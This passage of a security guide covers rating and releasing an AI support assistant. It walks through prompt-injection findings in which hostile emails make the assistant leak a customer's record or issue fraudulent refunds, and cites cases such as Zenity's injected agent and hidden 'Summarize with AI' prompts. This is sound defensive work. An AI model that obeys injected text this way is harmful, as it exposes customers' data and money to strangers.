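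The team should rehearse a withdrawal before approving a deep-tier model. It switches off Fernlea Chat in staging and measures the time until the last successful call. If the target is 15 minutes and a script is still calling the model an hour later, the team has learned that withdrawal is too slow and that the script is missing from the inventory.

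## Rating findings, deciding on release and retesting after changes

Even after the two models are approved, whoever decides whether the assistant can ship needs to know which of the testers' successful attacks matter. Suppose tests of the assistant's original design, before the engineers restricted its tools, produced three findings. One injected email makes the assistant write a rude reply. Another makes it send Priya Nolan's record to a stranger. A third makes it refund £30 for an order that never existed, but only in 2% of attempts.

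### From a test result to a finding

To turn a test log from a staging system into a finding, the tester answers five questions about the same attack in production.

| Question | Rude reply | Leaked record | Unauthorised refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attack? | Anyone with an email account | Anyone with an email account | Anyone with an email account |
| What do they gain? | An insult addressed to themselves | Another customer's name, address, phone number and orders | £30 |
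| Must a victim act? | No | No | No |
| How reliably does it work? | 40% of attempts | 30% of attempts | 2% of attempts |
| How many customers does it reach? | None besides the attacker | Anyone with an order | None directly, because the company pays |

The leaked record has a close precedent. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the security firm Zenity built a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Zenity emailed the replica a prompt injection, and it replied with customer data. The article expresses caution about security firms that exaggerate their discoveries but describes this report as sobering.

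### Microsoft, Google and CVSS

In August 2023, Microsoft extended its "bug bar", the guide its engineers use to rate vulnerabilities, to cover AI (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. It is Important if the same attack requires the user to click something. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, the injection is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible-AI principles. Microsoft also considers how easy an injection is to exploit, but the classification gives no thresholds for this.

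Google draws a similar line in the bug bounty for its AI products, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, while attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data are in scope. Google does pay for an injection if it causes a security failure rather than affecting only content. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the examples of an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

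The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which many vulnerability records still use, has a formula that an assessor can calculate by hand. For the leaked record, the attack works over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), and requires neither an account (0.85) nor any action by a victim (0.85). Multiplying these four values and 8.22 gives an exploitability score of 3.9. A serious loss of confidentiality has the value 0.56, and multiplying that by 6.42 gives an impact score of 3.6. The two scores add up to 7.5, which CVSS labels High.

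The next table applies all three schemes to the assistant. Google's rules cover only its own products, so that column is an analogy.

| Finding | Microsoft | Google's bounty | CVSS 3.1 | The team's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | Content-related issue | Out of scope | 0, or 5.3 if the assessor counts altered text as a loss of integrity | Product defect |
| Leaked record | Critical | In scope | 7.5, or 5.3 if the assessor considers one record a limited loss | Critical |
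| Refund, 2% of attempts | Probably Critical | Probably in scope | 5.3, or 3.7 if the low success rate counts as a special condition | High |

The refund is the hardest finding to rate. CVSS has no field for stolen money, so the assessor has to treat a false payment as a limited loss of integrity, which gives a rating of Low or Medium. Microsoft's wording doesn't quite fit either, because the assistant pays with the company's authority rather than another user's. The team rates the refund High because a stranger can take money repeatedly and the original tool has no overall limit. It ranks below the record because the company can replace the money from its own funds, but nobody can take back a leaked address.

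### Injections with no further effect

Neither Microsoft nor Google treats a prompt injection as a security vulnerability if it only changes a model's words. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, similarly lists prompt injections as ineligible in its bounty for the Copilot coding agent. It wants reports to show that the agent reached outside its assigned repository or that its changes landed without the required review. By contrast, 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI models, rates prompt injection itself from Low to High. It also accepts leaked system prompts, which Microsoft's classification puts out of scope.

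These differences lead to disputes. TecnetOne, a vendor's blog, describes one over Copilot, where Microsoft said the reported behaviour affected only the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that Copilot Chat's vendor didn't consider the attack a security issue because an existing feature, which makes users confirm that they trust a folder, should mitigate it.

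The vendors' rule is sensible for deciding what to pay for, since almost anyone can get a chatbot to write something odd, but it works less well as a measure of harm. Microsoft itself found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft says the prompts are meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source, which could bias its advice on health, finance and security. Such an attack harms the victim even though it takes no data and uses no privileged tool.

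Microsoft's classification also treats similar outputs differently depending on how the attacker caused them. A flaw is Critical if poisoned training data changes content shown to other users, but it is a content-related issue if an injection changes the same content. Suppose an intruder makes the support assistant send customers a false returns link. By a strict reading, that would be Critical if the intruder poisoned a model's training data and a content issue if the intruder edited a help article, even though customers could lose money on the fake page in either case.

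The team should therefore pass the rude reply to the product team but keep the injection behind it on record as an open weakness. If the engineers later give the assistant another tool, the same email might do more than make the assistant reply rudely.

### Why 2% can still be serious

Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker who sends 1,000 can expect about 20 refunds, or £600. CVSS is awkward to apply to attacks that usually fail but are easy to repeat. In version 3.1, an assessor has to decide whether such an attack has high complexity. Version 4.0 has a separate field for conditions like these, which covers attacks that may need many launches before one succeeds, but selecting it still lowers the score.

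A low rate should lower the severity when something outside the attacker's control limits the number of attempts. Suppose every claim needed a real order, and the refund software stopped accepting claims on an order after three refusals. An attacker with one order would then have about a 6% chance of a single refund. Blocking the sender's address after three attempts would help much less, because new addresses are free. A low rate should also lower the severity if each attempt requires a staff member to open a link, since people notice repeated requests.

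The kind of harm matters too. A company can absorb an occasional £30 loss, but one success is enough to expose a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. The team should therefore keep the Critical rating for the leaked record even if the engineers reduce the success rate from 30% to 2%.

Changing the prompt so that the refund attack works in 1% of attempts would halve the expected loss but leave the rating at High. The redesigned refund tool has a much larger effect because it rules out refunds for invented orders. The team can then close this finding and record a smaller one, that a dishonest customer can claim up to £30 in 90 days.

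### Adding up control ratings

Managers often want one number for the whole feature. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a careful attempt to calculate one. An assessor inspects specified files and rates each security control from 0 to 3. For rate limiting, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer organisation and 3 a limit that adapts to use. Rules then convert the control ratings into a "feasibility" level, also from 0 to 3, for each attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

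Under the framework's rules, a strong control can't make up for a missing one. Each mitigation gets the rating of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest substitute, whichever is lower. If any core mitigation for a technique gets 0, the technique's feasibility is 3, the highest level. For example, if access control and a payment limit were both core mitigations for refund fraud, a perfect login check with no payment limit would still leave refund fraud at 3. The framework also assumes that an attacker can keep trying, so it doesn't lower the rating of an attack that succeeds only 2% of the time.

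Huang and colleagues multiply each technique's feasibility by its impact and add the results to get a total. They tested 54 techniques on five open-source AI projects. Because a public repository doesn't show how anyone uses the software, they set every impact to 2, which makes 324 the highest possible total. They then recalculated the totals as if each project had fully implemented a set of eight controls, such as version pinning and vulnerability scanning.

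The totals fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one technique at the maximum level. The total for KServe, a program for serving models, fell from 198 to 184, entirely because seven techniques moved from feasibility 1 to 0. Its 19 techniques at level 3 stayed there. When Huang and colleagues actually added an SBOM and a code scanner to copies of two projects, one technique in each moved from 1 to 0, and again no technique dropped below level 3.

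Adding the ratings assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, but the scale only ranks the levels. Going from 3 to 2 may not reduce danger as much as going from 1 to 0. Addition also assumes that small improvements in several places can make up for one large weakness. Suppose the team rates six of the support assistant's attack paths. In one design all six get 1, and in another four get 0 and two get 3. Both total 6, but the second design lets a stranger read customer records and take refunds. Multiplying by impact creates the same problem, because an easy attack with minor effects can get the same score as a difficult one with severe effects. A control that counts towards ten techniques also affects the total more than one that counts towards two, however important each is.

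Huang and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling the total a heuristic summary and relying mainly on how many techniques are at each level. They used formal checks to prove several properties, including that strengthening a control can never raise a technique's feasibility. These proofs show that the calculation is consistent, but they aren't evidence that the levels predict real attacks.

The inputs also depend on judgement. Two assessors rated 15 controls in each of two projects and gave identical ratings in 60% of cases. The rest differed by one level, except for KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor rated 0 and the other 2. They tended to disagree when the documentation described a practice but no file showed software enforcing it. The rules also affect the total. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before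 and after the improvements, so the total could no longer distinguish them.

A security team can use this method to find missing controls and check whether a release has lost any. The team should report the worst path and the number of paths at level 3, and should never set a passing total.

### The release decision

The team agrees on the conditions for release before it sees the results, as it does for the acceptance tests. For the support assistant, any of these would block the launch:

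- an outsider can obtain another person's data or take money without an enforced overall limit;
- a check in ordinary code fails, even once;
- a path that needed a test has no result;
- the logs can't show what was in the context when the assistant acted;
- nobody has successfully tested the off switch.

The leaked record and the original refund tool both meet the first condition, so the assistant can't ship until the engineers have restricted the lookup and refund tools and the testers have tried the attacks again. The rude reply can wait. In general, a fix can wait if ordinary code already limits the harm, someone has accepted the remaining risk, and the fix has a deadline. The team should agree in advance what happens if the deadline passes. For example, it could turn off the refund tool until the fix is ready.

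The security team describes the residual risk but shouldn't be the one to accept it. That decision belongs to someone who answers for the losses and has the authority to switch the feature off, such as the head of customer support. A useful record is specific:

> An attacker with many real customer accounts could take up to £600 a day, or £1,800 over a bank-holiday weekend if nobody responds to the alerts. The head of customer support has accepted this risk until 31 March 2027, or until someone changes a refund limit.

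The real record would include the person's name. If that person leaves the company, their successor has to accept the risk again or have it fixed. A record that said only "Some prompt injection risk remains" would be much less useful, because nobody could tell later whether a loss was within the risk the company had accepted.

A staged rollout limits the damage from anything the tests missed. At first, staff approve every reply and refund. The assistant then works without approval for 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone. The software should choose customers by account. If it chose 5% of emails at random, an attacker could resend a message until the assistant handled it without approval. The refund limit can grow with each stage, starting at £30 a day across all customers.

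With 1,000 emails a day, the 5% stage covers about 700 emails in two weeks. If none causes a leak, the leak rate for ordinary email is probably below about 0.4%. This result gives little information about attackers, who may not have noticed the assistant yet. Two weeks without a leak is therefore a reason to move to the next stage, but not to relax any controls.

Staff should be able to turn off individual actions without withdrawing the whole model. For example, they should be able to stop refunds while the assistant continues to answer questions, or stop outgoing email while it continues to sort tickets. To test the refund switch, a tester turns refunds off after the model has requested one but before the money leaves. The refund should fail. If it goes through, the switch probably only hides the tool from the model, and requests already in the queue still reach the payment provider. The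 tester should repeat the exercise at night with the person on call, because the only engineer with permission to use the switch may be on holiday.

### Changes that trigger retesting

A release decision covers the version that the team tested. The amount of retesting depends on which part changed.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Model version or settings | The regression suite, plus new adaptive attacks on the most harmful paths |
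| System prompt or tool description | The regression suite, including ordinary emails |
| New tool | Scripted requests that try to exceed its limits, and attacks from each group of writers |
| New data source | A check of who can write to it, and attacks that start there |
| Wider permission or higher limit | Scripted limit tests, new ratings for related findings and a new risk acceptance |
| Filter, file parser or serving software | Real emails and attachments sent through the whole system |
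| Adapter or its training data | Poisoning checks and accuracy tests |
| A new kind of attack elsewhere | Several versions of that attack |

A permission change can make an old finding more severe without affecting the attack's success rate. If the company raises the refund limit from £30 to £300, a successful attack is worth ten times as much, even if the model hasn't changed.

Engineers will forget some of these triggers, so the deployment software should check for them. It can compute a hash over the model name, settings, prompt, tool descriptions, permissions and package list, then compare it with the hash in the latest test report. If the hashes differ, the software blocks the release until the team runs the required tests. The software can't detect when a new group gains access to an existing data source, so the owner still has to report that.

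Fixes need retesting too. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, researchers at 1Password tested AI-written patches for software flaws in August 2026. Of these patches, 49.3% left at least one existing way to exploit the flaw, and another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the application behaved. Only about a quarter were clean. The patches were for conventional code, where a tester can usually tell whether the flaw is gone. For the support assistant, the tester should rerun the original attack, try new wordings and other channels, and confirm that honest customers still get their refunds.

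### Logs and outside reports

In production, the assistant keeps much the same logs as in staging, along with the prompt version. These logs contain customer data, so they need their own access limits and deletion date. The company might keep the full text for 30 days and a shorter record of actions for a year.

Refused requests are often the first warning of an attack. If the model tries to look up an order that doesn't belong to the sender, the lookup service will block the request and prevent any loss. But an honest email rarely leads to such a request, so someone should read that ticket. Alerts are also useful for an unusual phrase that appears in many tickets, a sudden rise in refunds, and any difference between the model's raw reply and the email sent.

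Outsiders will report problems that don't show up in the logs if the company makes reporting easy. Tenable first contacted GitHub about its Copilot finding on 9 July 2025. GitHub insisted on a reporting platform that Tenable couldn't use, and Tenable didn't get a case opened until 6 August, through Microsoft. A published email address that a security engineer reads would have avoided most of that delay.

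Open reporting channels also attract bad reports. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google paused intake of reports about flaws in its open-source products on 1 October 2026 because invalid, AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long.

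The support team can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that is quick to check. It could publish the order number of an invented customer whose record contains a secret phrase. A reporter who quotes the phrase has proved that the assistant leaks records, without seeing a real customer's data. The reporter should also supply the exact email and say how many attempts the attack took. If an attack works 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time, and so may wrongly reject a valid report. The engineer would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of reproducing it.

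*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) gives a broader reason for confusion: AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. A company can help by stating in its policy which effects it treats as security problems. Google will also automatically publish reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Those reports should be a good source of new test cases.

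### Responding to an injection

An engineer can often fix a conventional flaw with one update, but blocking one malicious email doesn't fix a prompt injection flaw, because the attacker can reword the email or move the text to a delivery note. A patch can close one route by which data leaves, as Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak did, though the first fix was incomplete. Microsoft fixed a later Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, on its own servers, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* notes that the technique may affect other AI models.

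Changing the model takes longer. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google's safety teams need details such as the model version and the user's context to diagnose content problems, and that the remedy is long-term training across the whole model. The support company can't train Fernlea Chat, so it can only send Fernlea the evidence and protect its own systems in the meantime.

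Suppose an alert shows that the assistant has emailed a customer's record to a stranger. The person on call would work through these steps:

1. Switch off the order lookup or outgoing email, and save the logs before the system deletes them.
2. Find out what left the company, then search earlier tickets for similar wording and for the same sequence of tool requests.
3. Remove the hostile text from every place that could feed it back to the model, including help articles, customer records and any memory.
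4. Correct the software limit that should have stopped the action, and only then adjust the prompt or filter.
5. Attack the repaired version with new wordings, and restore the tool in stages.

The team closes the incident when the assistant can no longer cause that harm, which may be long after the original email stops working. It also has to consider its customers. Under UK and EU data-protection law, the company must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

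### Legal duties and standards

Some companies must also be able to show this work to a regulator or customer. The applicable rules depend on what the product does and how the company supplies it.

| Rule or standard | Status | Products it covers | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | Security measures and test reports |
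| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Hardware and software products sold in the EU | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | AI models and systems that someone will deploy | Baseline security over the whole life cycle |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft in December 2025, voluntary | Any organisation that uses AI or faces AI-enabled attacks | Outcomes from NIST's cybersecurity framework |

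Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model fail. The technical documentation for such a system must describe its security measures and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the postponement became law on 27 July. The requirements now apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. An assistant that answers email about kettles probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it.

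The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", so a support assistant that runs only on the shop's own servers is probably outside it. If the company sold an internet-connected kettle whose app depended on the assistant, the assistant could count as part of the product. After learning that attackers were exploiting a vulnerability in it, the manufacturer would then have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notification. The reporting duties also cover products that were on sale before the duties began. Since an injection may never have a complete fix, the company should decide in advance what it would report as the corrective measure, such as disabling a tool or enforcing a new limit.

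ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025. ETSI (2026) says its requirements follow the life cycle of an AI system, and lists data poisoning among the risks it addresses. According to the Slovenian entry in iTeh's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), the standard isn't meant for academics who build systems only for research. The Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. A supplier's claim to meet the standard is therefore useful evidence of its security work, but not proof of compliance with the AI Act.

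NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first overlaps much with this assessment. A company that cites the profile should name the version, because the December 2025 text was a draft for comment.

The same records can serve most of these purposes. For each release, the team keeps the inventory, path table, test reports, ratings, risk acceptances and incident log together, with dates and version numbers. If a regulator or a large customer later asks why the company allowed the assistant to pay refunds, the team can show the evidence it had at the time.
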